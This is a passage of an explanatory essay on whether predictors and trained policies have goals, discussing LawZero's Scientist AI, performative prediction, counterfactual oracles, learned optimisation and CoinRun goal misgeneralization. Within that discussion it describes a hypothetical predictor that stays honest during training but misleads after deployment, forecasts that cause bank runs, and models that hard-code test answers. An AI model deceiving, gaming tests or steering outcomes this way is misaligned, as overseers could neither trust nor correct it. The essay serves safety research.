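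Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recorded play and practised only in its world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data, and better than systems that only imitated the recordings. That supports the idea that practice inside a good enough predictor can replace practice in the real environment. But the practice still needed a goal, which a reward supplied. The policy's parameters store what it learned from that reward, so giving Dreamer a goal it has never practised would mean training it again.

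Planning is also vulnerable to errors in the world model that imitation largely avoids. If the model wrongly predicts food behind one of a thousand doors, a robot that copies others will rarely go there, but a planner that checks every door will go straight to it, because it chooses the best predicted outcome even when the prediction is wrong.

### A goal written in the prompt

Someone can give a language model a goal by writing it at the top of the prompt. A program around the model, often called a scaffold, then runs the model in a loop, carrying out its commands and feeding back the real results. Fornasiere and colleagues describe scaffolding as one easy way to give a language model goals. Qin and colleagues' tests on software problems show that scaffolding can work to some extent on a model that has had no post-training.

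A goal in a base model's prompt is another condition, but it describes what someone wanted instead of what they got. This avoids selecting for luck. In the choice between 5 and the gamble, most people who got 10 were lucky gamblers, but a careful investor who wanted the highest average payment would have taken the safe option. So a prompt that describes the investor should work better than one that describes the result. However, the model also copies people's mistakes, because people don't always know how to get what they want.

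Self-delusion can affect these loops too, because the record includes the model's own output. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a customer tells it that the menu is tacos, it agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Real results give a loop some protection because they also enter the record. For example, if a command fails, the model can use the error message to predict that a competent programmer would try something else.

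The scaffold can also choose among the model's answers. Suppose it prompts a model for ten routes through a building, then for the probability that each leads to food, and sends the robot along the route with the highest probability. Every answer from the model is still a prediction, and the ranking is in the line of code that picks the highest probability, as it was in the corridor example.

A chatbot's prompt can specify less, because post-training has already taught the model to follow instructions. Two prompts can give it opposite goals, but its tendency to pursue the goal it is given comes from its parameters, as does any refusal to pursue one of them.

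### Is the model the agent, or the whole system?

One way to find out where a goal is located is to try to reverse it and see what has to change:

| System | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | The return that someone asks for |
| V-JEPA 2 with a planner | The goal picture |
| Dreamer | The reward, followed by new training |
| Base model in a loop | The goal in the prompt |
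| Chatbot in a loop | The goal in the prompt, and perhaps also its post-training |

When a picture or a number is enough to specify the goal, it seems wrong to say that the predictor wants anything. The same parameters would work equally well for the opposite goal, just as a map works for someone leaving a city or heading for it. The whole system does behave in a goal-directed way, however, and as one would expect on the Humean view, this requires both the prediction and the ranking.

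A predictor can have almost all the abilities an agent needs without having a goal, just as an encyclopaedia of poisons contains almost everything a poisoner needs to know but has no goal. One could object that a large predictor may already be nearly an agent, since it has billions of parameters and does all the difficult work, while a ranking like the corridor robot's adds only one line of code. This objection confuses ability with purpose, but it is a good reason to be careful about what people connect to a capable predictor.

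The comparison with a map has limits, though. A traveller who loses her map still has a destination, and she can look for another map or ask for directions. A line of code that picks the larger of two numbers can do none of this without the model. If anything here is an agent, it is the combination of scaffold and model, so it would be misleading to call the scaffold the agent and the model its tool.

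Prompts make it harder to separate the goal from the model's predictions. Suppose someone tells a language model to order a dinner that her daughter will enjoy. The prompt doesn't rank any dishes, so the model has to predict that the girl would probably prefer pizza to oysters and that a meal arriving at midnight would be no use. The model therefore predicts nearly all of the ranking that guides its choice, and the prompt only determines whose preferences it predicts. If it predicts them badly, the system will pursue the wrong dinner, even though the instruction was fine and nobody gave the model a goal of its own.

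Even a system built to prevent actions needs a simple ranking of outcomes. Bengio and colleagues propose using a predictor to estimate the probability that another AI's action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk is too high. People have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept, because even accurate predictions don't determine either.

A goal that starts outside the model may become part of it through training. Suppose the corridor's engineers save the trips of the robot that acts on predictions of what successful robots did, and train a new model to imitate it. The new model gives "left" a probability of 0.87, even when its input doesn't mention food. If they keep only its successful trips and train again, the probability rises to 0.97, and after another round to 0.99. Every update is ordinary training to predict the next action in a log, but Russo shows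 that if developers collect fresh attempts after every small update, the procedure is the same as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from the size of the steps.

Training in the one corridor produces only a habit. But as with imitation, training in many different corridors would favour a network that works out where the food is, and the robot would then go after food even when nobody asked it to.

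## Whether a predictor can stay free of goals of its own

Training a model on successful trips can give it a goal, even if it started out only predicting. LawZero hopes to build a capable predictor that doesn't acquire goals this way. Its plan, Scientist AI, goes back to a 2025 paper in which Bengio and colleagues warned about AI agents that can plan and act across almost any task. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the plan a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about.

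Fornasiere and colleagues do not count accuracy as a goal, because they think a goal must have plausible alternatives. A chess engine built to win could just as easily be built to lose, whereas a body of evidence and a set of starting assumptions normally fix a single probability for each event. A training objective that scores forecasts also ranks forecasts rather than outcomes. It can rank 0.3 above 0.99 as a forecast of a bank run without ranking a run above no run.

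This is a good answer as long as the forecast can't affect what happens. If it can, ranking forecasts by accuracy may amount to ranking outcomes.

### Recording who claimed what

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that ordinary text teaches a model to imitate how people pursue goals and also contains many false claims. LawZero's remedy for both problems is contextualisation, rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true claim that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

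Bengio and colleagues treat direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. They treat nearly everything else as a "communication act", a record of who said something, where and when. Suppose a thousand websites claim that the food in the corridor is on the right, while a camera has recorded it on the left nine times in ten. An ordinary language model may learn to write "right". A model trained on data contextualised in this way would have to explain both the camera's record and the claims, perhaps by inferring that the websites copied one another.

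A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements, and the predictor gives it a probability. Users can then ask how likely X is to be true instead of what a person would say about it. The predictor treats a story in which an AI begs its makers not to switch it off as evidence about the story's author, not as text to continue. LawZero hopes this will keep the predictor from copying human drives such as self-preservation.

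The predictor will still represent people's goals. Bengio and colleagues accept this because predicting a schemer is different from being one. They also argue that contextualisation loses no information, so someone could recover next-word probabilities by asking the predictor how likely each continuation of a text is. A program that sampled from those answers would be an imitator again, so contextualisation changes what the training encourages but doesn't limit what someone could build with the result.

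It also suggests that a model that predicts everything could record a claim about what is good, such as "torture is wrong", as something that somebody said, which people can accept whatever they think about moral truth. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. That fits the Humean view, but on the anti-Humean view, the predictor might start to care if the Explainer proposed "torture is wrong" as a possible truth and the evidence supported it.

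Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. Someone also has to decide which scientific claims are secure enough to count as facts. Bengio and colleagues count the Earth's orbit around the Sun as a fact, for example, but most scientific writing would enter the data as claims.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A published forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts, even if the forecaster does nothing else. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a run on a bank.

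Suppose a run has a chance of 0.3 if the published forecast is below one half, and 0.99 otherwise, because a gloomy forecast makes people withdraw their money. Both 0.3 and 0.99 are then accurate forecasts. A standard way to score a forecast is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The expected losses are

−0.3 × ln 0.3 − 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.61 for a forecast of 0.3, and

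−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06 for a forecast of 0.99.

The second forecast scores better because it makes the outcome almost certain. Suppose a company uses a separate forecasting model in each of many regions and keeps the models with the lowest prediction losses. It will tend to keep the ones that cause bank runs, even if nobody at the company wants runs and no model represents why it was kept.

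Training on a fixed dataset works differently. Suppose the data cover 1,000 past cases in which the published forecast was below one half, and 300 of them ended in a run:

| Forecast | Expected loss if published | Average loss on the past cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 3.23 |

On the past cases, 0.99 does very badly, because 700 of the banks survived and no forecast made now can change that.

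The difference is easier to see if the chance of a run, p(q), rises smoothly with the published forecast q. The expected loss is L(q) = −p(q) × ln q − (1 − p(q)) × ln(1 − q), and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p(q)) / (q(1 − q)) + p′(q) × ln((1 − q) / q).

The first term pushes the forecast towards the real probability and disappears when they match. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the world. Training on fixed data has only the first term, because the outcomes in the data don't change with q.

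The second term can favour a wrong forecast. If p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, the only accurate forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.69. Publishing 0.84 raises the chance of a run to about 0.70. That forecast is 14 percentage points too high, but its expected loss is lower, at about 0.67.

Fixed data don't remove every risk, because developers eventually collect new data. Suppose that in the original example an early model publishes 0.6 by mistake. Nearly every bank fails, and a new model trained only on those outcomes predicts 0.99, which keeps coming true. Retraining has made the runs permanent, even though nobody selected models for causing them. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later events to the dataset for a new training run. They would also train the predictor to treat a published forecast as an intervention, which is the correction that prevents self-delusion. A good enough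 model could then learn that the high forecasts had caused the runs, but only if the data also showed what happens after lower forecasts.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance excludes this kind of selection. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the real or predicted effects of publishing its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between saved versions of a model by how accurate they proved after release. The ban covers good outcomes too, so developers may not reward a predictor for preventing bank runs. They can still train it to answer questions about consequences, such as how likely a run would be if someone published the answer 0.99.

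Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the starting assumptions. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, its answers stay the same when equally likely futures swap places. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version the same way at every update.

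They illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability of "up" between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore hold the number near 5 by giving "up" a probability of 3/4 below 5 and 1/4 above it. All its forecasts would be accurate, just as a robot that always moves as it predicts is accurate whichever way it goes. But swapping up and down turns this predictor into one that steers towards −5, so it isn't consequence-invariant. An invariant predictor must give "up" at 3 the same probability as "down" at −3, and must give each a probability of 1/2 at 0.

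The protection has gaps. Swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is, so a predictor that always steers the number back to 0 passes the test. Most real outcomes also have no such mirror image. For example, it is hard to think of a relabelling that swaps a future in which one company controls most of the world's computers with one in which it doesn't, while keeping everything else equally likely. Bengio and colleagues call the number of available symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

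They require the training process to be invariant, rather than every predictor it produces along the way, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors by chance. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they haven't fully worked out how the mathematical definition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### Predict-O-Matic and the counterfactual oracle

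Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored these worries in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). People at a company with a powerful prediction machine argue about whether it will manipulate the world with self-fulfilling prophecies. One reply is that training only corrects the machine's past errors and doesn't look ahead for predictions that would make the future easier to predict, which is the point about the missing second term.

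Demski also raises the possibility that parts of the machine might compete for influence like traders in a prediction market. Suppose training strengthens a part according to how much it improves on the other parts' forecast. If the others give an event a probability of 0.01, and one part gives it 0.99 and can make it happen, that part gains ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. Ensuring an event that the others already put at 0.9 gains it at most 0.11. Such parts would benefit most from causing events the others consider unlikely, so the machine could make the world harder to predict. Training on fixed data prevents this because no part can cause the events that decide its score, but a machine that keeps learning from whatever follows its predictions lacks that protection.

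In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove an oracle's incentive to choose answers for their effect on readers. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, a device erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. The oracle receives a score for accuracy only when this happens, so influencing readers can't improve its score. If the chance of a bank run is 0.3 when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle's best answer is 0.3. That answer is accurate when people do read it.

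But this works only because 0.3 is below one half. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.6, the oracle would answer 0.6, and publishing that answer would raise the chance to 0.99. The oracle would cause a run without any incentive to do so, and its forecast would be wrong. In general, such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody received its answer. Withholding the answer may itself have effects, since people who expected one might change their plans. The oracle must also optimise only its current score, or it could use one answer to make later questions easier.

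Fornasiere and colleagues adapt this idea. They propose asking the predictor how likely the event would be if it gave a particular answer, q, and repeating this for different values of q. For the bank, it should reply 0.3 for every q below one half and 0.99 for the rest. The predictor then doesn't have to choose between the two accurate forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem. For example, if nobody has ever published a forecast above one half, there is no direct evidence of what would happen if someone did.

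Something still has to decide which forecast to publish. LawZero gives this job to the scaffold, which must follow rules that people can inspect. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. If several would, Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the one with the lower predicted risk of harm, which here is 0.3. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. That rule also selects 0.3 here, but it could do harm in a different case. Suppose any forecast below one half calms people and lowers the chance of a run to 0.02, while any other forecast makes it 0.6. The less committal forecast is 0.6, so the rule would choose it and make a run thirty times as likely as if the scaffold had published 0.02. Avoiding this requires a ranking of outcomes, which LawZero's design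 puts in the scaffold, just as the corridor robot's ranking is in its code.

### Would the best predictor be a goal-seeker?

A more serious worry remains even when the data are completely fixed. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), considered the possibility that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which need not be the goal its developers trained it for. Applied to a predictor, the argument runs roughly as follows:

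1. Predicting a complicated world requires general reasoning, because memorised rules fail in new situations.
2. General reasoning involves constant choices, such as which evidence to examine and when to stop thinking.
3. Training makes these choices effective, so a very good predictor may come to choose whatever serves some goal.
4. After deployment, the same ability could find other ways to serve the goal, such as giving answers that mislead people.

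The move from the second step to the third is doubtful. A chess program chooses which positions to examine next, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off. It chooses only among computations, and nothing in it ranks being on against being off. A predictor could likewise become very good at directing its own reasoning without ranking anything outside that reasoning.

Still, the argument works even if goal-seeking isn't the only way to predict well, as long as some goal-seekers predict as well as an honest model throughout training. For example, a goal-seeker might answer every training question honestly because it can tell that the question comes from old data, then start misleading people once the questions mention later dates. Its loss on the old data would be the same as an honest predictor's.

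One reply is that equal loss doesn't show that training is likely to produce a goal-seeker. A model that predicts perfectly in training and then crashes, or outputs only pictures of paperclips, would have the same loss, yet nobody expects to get one. Gradual training may also work against the goal-seeker. Before it could recognise training reliably, it would sometimes give a misleading answer to a training question by mistake, and training would weaken whatever caused that answer. Planning how to deceive also uses capacity that could improve its predictions.

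These are good reasons to doubt that a deceptive predictor is the most likely result, but they don't show that it is very unlikely, because planning is useful for prediction in a way that crashing isn't. A network that already plans well might need only a small change to acquire a harmful goal. How often training would make such a change depends on which networks it tends to produce, and nobody has a good theory of that for highly capable systems.

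In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that advanced models that imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. People are very unlikely to do the things that would cause extinction, they argue, so a good enough imitator would be very unlikely to do them too. They also rebut six arguments to the contrary. Most of these involve a part of the imitator taking over the model's behaviour to pursue its own goals, which Cohen and Hutter find implausible in each case.

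Log loss gives this some support. Suppose the people in the data never press a certain button, but part of the model pushes the predicted probability of pressing it up to one half. Every training example that includes the button adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so training will quickly correct this. If no training example includes the button, the tendency to press it doesn't increase the loss, and the argument depends on how the model generalises. The same gap appeared in the example of the gate that none of the logged robots had encountered.

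Cohen is also an author of both Scientist AI papers, which treat copied human drives as a danger. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument, since an imitator might lie to avoid being switched off, as a frightened person might, without threatening human survival. But their argument doesn't apply directly to Scientist AI, whose predictor isn't supposed to act like a person. LawZero needed a different argument to show that the predictor won't act more dangerously than a person would.

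### The safety bound

Training a Scientist AI starts with a random network, which is too incoherent to pursue a goal. The training target is a network that gives honest probabilities, which reflect only the evidence and the starting assumptions. The theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the chance that the network is dangerous at any step in between.

A guardrail in the scaffold can screen answers for their effect on a particular harm, H, that the designers specify. Before releasing an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of H if the answer is released and if nothing is. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set limit. Suppose H is a bank run, which has a probability of 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast. Releasing a forecast of 0.3 would leave that probability unchanged, but releasing 0.99 would raise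 it to 0.99. The log-odds would rise from −0.85 to 4.60, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the second forecast.

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit that the designers have set. Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the harm its answers would do. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, and define two quantities:

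- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within any band.

At every training step,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For instance, if at most two in a billion random networks in any band are dangerous, and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most two in a million. This is because the predictor is always in one of the bands during training, and within each band the chance that it is dangerous is at most the product of those two limits, so the average over the bands can't be higher.

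The bands matter because training is supposed to make accurate predictors far more common than they are among random networks. Comparing only predictors with the same loss removes that effect, so the comparison can test whether training favours dangerous predictors for any reason other than their accuracy.

The bound is useful only if C and R are small enough, and the theorem doesn't prove that they are. A finite C restricts little, since a share can never exceed 100 per cent. If one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous, training can't multiply that share by more than a billion, so if C were close to a billion, the bound would rule out almost nothing.

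Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. To cause this harm, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 important messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

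They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But we should doubt that a neural network's errors are independent, because it uses the same parameters to answer every question. A single false rule, such as "messages that sound caring are safe", could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The share of dangerous predictors would then be closer to the share that learn that rule, which might be large. A hidden goal would also coordinate the errors. Bengio and colleagues recognise that R could be much larger if harmful errors follow common patterns among networks with the same loss, and they don't rule this out.

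They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That excludes one important route, but the argument about goal-seekers suggests another. If planning ability lowers the loss quickly, training may favour networks that plan, and a larger share of those might be dangerous than of other networks. Training would then favour dangerous predictors without rewarding any consequence. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such links by checking whether anything the training process responds to, such as the size of its updates, predicts which networks are dangerous.

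The inequality itself needs only the limit on how much training can enrich the dangerous share, together with the condition that training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. The wider case for safety also assumes that:

- the training data are contextualised, and nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer the system;
- the training objective reaches its minimum only at the honest probabilities;
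- the training process is consequence-invariant;
- an honest predictor behind the guardrail would itself stay within the limit on harm, even if many small risks add up.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. To penalize a goal-seeker that becomes dishonest when questions mention later dates, the objective would have to assign a loss to its answers about the future, where nobody has observed the correct answers. The honest probabilities would supply them, but calculating those generally takes too much computation. LawZero's approach relies instead on making the predictor's many answers consistent with one another and with the data. It is uncertain how well that would expose a set of answers that is consistent but dishonest.

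The case does not cover misuse by people, honest mistakes, attacks through cleverly worded questions, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact. It also measures danger by the honest probabilities rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that helps someone sell it as a sweetener could cause great harm without counting as dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

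### Hidden knowledge and learning without acting

Even a predictor that gives good answers might have beliefs that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of uncovering these beliefs eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer is meant to help by putting reasons into ordinary language. The predictor then assigns a probability to each reason separately, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. If a hidden plan affected an answer, it should either appear among the reasons or leave inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues concede that this covers only what the system can put into words, and that a goal-seeker in the network's parameters could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They then rely on the bound, because such distortions would have to be coordinated. The Explainer is therefore an extra check against hidden goals, and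 the main protection is still the claim that R and C are small.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises two different objections. The first is that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. LawZero would reply that the guardrail should block the plan if releasing it is too risky. That is reasonable, but the predictor would have to foresee what people would do with the plan and what the resulting agent would do, which is much harder than recognising a recipe for poison.

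The second objection is that a system can't discover causes without acting. In the corridor, logs might show that food is usually near the light. The light might attract people who leave food there, or someone might put the light wherever the food already is. A robot could find out by moving the light, but a predictor that only reads the logs may not be able to tell. A commenter replied that some assumptions help a great deal, for example that causes come before effects and that people's claims about causes are usually right. Records of other people's experiments would help too.

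Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would average over two theories that still fit the evidence equally well, and would have no drive to find out which is right. The active inference robot with no preferences, by contrast, goes wherever it can learn most. If experiments are necessary, people or the scaffold will have to choose them. This objection is therefore mainly about how capable the system would be, and it gives developers a reason to add the kind of agency that LawZero wants to keep out of the predictor.

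### What LawZero still has to build

In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Wiblin that building the system would take a lot of engineering over the next year or two. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. The July paper contains requirements and proofs, but no full implementation and no experiments on a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say the predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate human goals. But they think fine-tuning such a model on contextualised data could provide some early evidence about whether the approach works.

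Researchers can't calculate R or C directly in practice, but they could train many predictors and search each loss band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because very few random networks predict well enough to fall in the low-loss bands that matter most.

LawZero is already working towards agents. Bengio told Wiblin that an honest predictor could estimate the probability that an action would achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that a program could choose actions using these estimates. He also described modifying the predictor's training for this purpose, and believes similar mathematics can provide similar guarantees. In the simplest version, the goals would come from outside the predictor, as they do for a planner with a world model. But if developers trained the predictor on the results of the agent's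 actions, they would bring back the selection for consequences that the design is meant to exclude, and the July theorem would no longer apply.

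## Where belief and desire fit trained policies, and where they do not

On the Humean view, a system that acts well should contain two kinds of state, one that represents how things are and one that represents what is better. Developers don't build this division into a trained policy. They start with a network of random weights and adjust them until its behaviour earns reward.

In REINFORCE, the simplest version of this method, the rule for adjusting the parameters θ is

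new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here a is the action the policy took in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α controls the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

Suppose the corridor robot's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of going left, which starts at 0, so the robot goes left half the time. Food earns a reward of 1, no food earns 0, and α is 1. If the robot goes left and finds food, the rule adds 0.5 to θ, which raises the probability of going left to about 0.62. If it goes right and finds food, the rule subtracts 0.5, and if it finds nothing, θ stays the same. The average change on the first trip is

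0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.175,

so over many trips the robot comes to favour the left. The reward appears in the rule only as a multiplier. The robot never observes it, and when training ends, all that remains is a number that makes the robot go left.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that want reward, though people often say it does. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not have anything to do with reward. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never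 strengthened a tendency to seek the button.

One objection is that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should favour those that seek reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the object the robot must reach to earn reward is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. This shows that training doesn't single out reward-seeking, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. A robot that binned rubbish only to get the reward would receive the same updates as one that cared about the rubbish.

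Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares one kind of reinforcement learner to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates those desires. The reward belongs to the demon. The agent might learn about the demon and try to please it, but the demon could also influence the agent all its life without the agent ever taking an interest in the demon.

In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner acknowledges that language models weaken one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had given it other goals. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it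 to arise spontaneously.

He also distinguishes reward-seeking from the cheating that developers often see, such as when a model writes the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. Finding an unintended way to pass doesn't show that the model cares about the reward for passing. A commenter suggests that some models want something in between, which is to "solve the task" in whatever sense the tests check. That would be closer to what earned reward than to what the user intended. Turner concedes that we have no reliable way to tell such motives apart, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

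### Policies that also estimate value

Many systems learn both what to do and how much reward to expect. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value of each situation. Training then scales each update to the policy by the reward minus the critic's estimate. A robot that goes left half the time finds food on 55 per cent of its trips, so an accurate critic's estimate is 0.55. Finding food on the left now adds 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.23, to θ, and finding none there subtracts about 0.28. Only the actor chooses actions, so developers can delete the critic after training without changing the robot's behaviour.

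Other designs store an estimate for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. In the corridor, the estimates would be 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, and deleting them would leave the robot unable to choose.

These two numbers are hard to classify as beliefs or desires. The robot learned them by correcting them against what happened, as it would a belief, but it also uses them to rank and choose its actions, as it would a desire. They are expected utilities, which combine a forecast with a ranking. Someone with different preferences couldn't separate the two, because an estimate of 0.9 might mean a 90 per cent chance of a full portion or the certainty of nine tenths of one. A system can therefore act well with a single state that serves as both belief and desire, as long as what it is rewarded for stays the same.

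### Applying direction of fit to a network

On the direction-of-fit test, a belief changes in response to contrary evidence and a desire does not. During training, every weight (the parameters that connect the parts of a network) can change in response to error or reward, including those that make the robot go after food. In use, no weight changes. By this test, all the weights look like beliefs during training and like desires afterwards. The same would be true of a weather model's weights, which nobody thinks are desires.

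The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* helps explain why the test works better for people. In a trained agent, learning and acting are separate processes, and only acting continues after release. People do both at once, so we can watch a person give up a belief while keeping a desire.

Testing activations, the temporary values a network computes from each input, works better than testing weights. A robot with a camera may have an activation that follows the food from side to side, like the detective's list. If its input also includes a goal, another activation may represent the goal and stay the same while the food is out of reach, like the shopper's list.

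A robot that has only ever had to fetch food may not represent a goal. It could have an activation for "food on the left" and a positive weight from that activation to the motor command for going left. Making the weight negative would send the robot away from the food. The preference is then in the weight, and no activation represents food as something to get.

Another reply is to apply the test to the whole system. If a robot keeps trying different routes until it has food, we can reasonably say that it is changing the world to match a goal, which fits Smith's account of desires as dispositions to act. However, this shows only that the robot behaves as we would expect if it contained two separate states.

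*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues from direction of fit that the world can confirm a machine's beliefs but not its desires, so a machine can derive new desires only from those it already has. On this view, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, could want to move a pawn because it wants a winning position, but it could never come to want paperclips by getting better at chess. The paper accepts that outside influences, such as a programmer or natural selection, can give a machine other desires. Reinforcement learning is also an outside influence, so the argument at most limits what a system can come to want without further training.

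### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of a policy that learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

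In every level, the reward function correctly ranked getting the coin above missing it. But during training, the agent received the same updates for moving right whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Putting the coin in random places in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

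Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places. The presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent following those estimates should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The system therefore contained a ranking that fitted part of the agent's behaviour but didn't control it, a possibility Davidson warned of in his point about causes.

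These results fit both an agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end and one that had a habit of moving right. The agent could cross levels it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised a sequence of moves. It adapted its means to its circumstances, as goal-directed behaviour requires. But a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" could produce most of the same behaviour. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it forever with the coin in view behind it. It might have wanted to get further right, or been repeating what used to work. That agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and better dodging could explain the difference.

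Researchers could help separate the two explanations by testing the agent on a level where it must first walk a long way left to reach the right-hand end. An agent that wanted to reach the end would take the detour if it could plan one, while an agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such experiment could settle exactly what an agent wants. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and each of these answers could be made more specific. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too strong, because experiments can rule out some descriptions even if they never leave exactly one. The permeable wall, for example, ruled out the idea that the agent was trying to stay at the wall.

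### Plans in a network without a built-in world model

Behaviour doesn't settle these questions, partly because it doesn't show how the network chooses its actions. Researchers have looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

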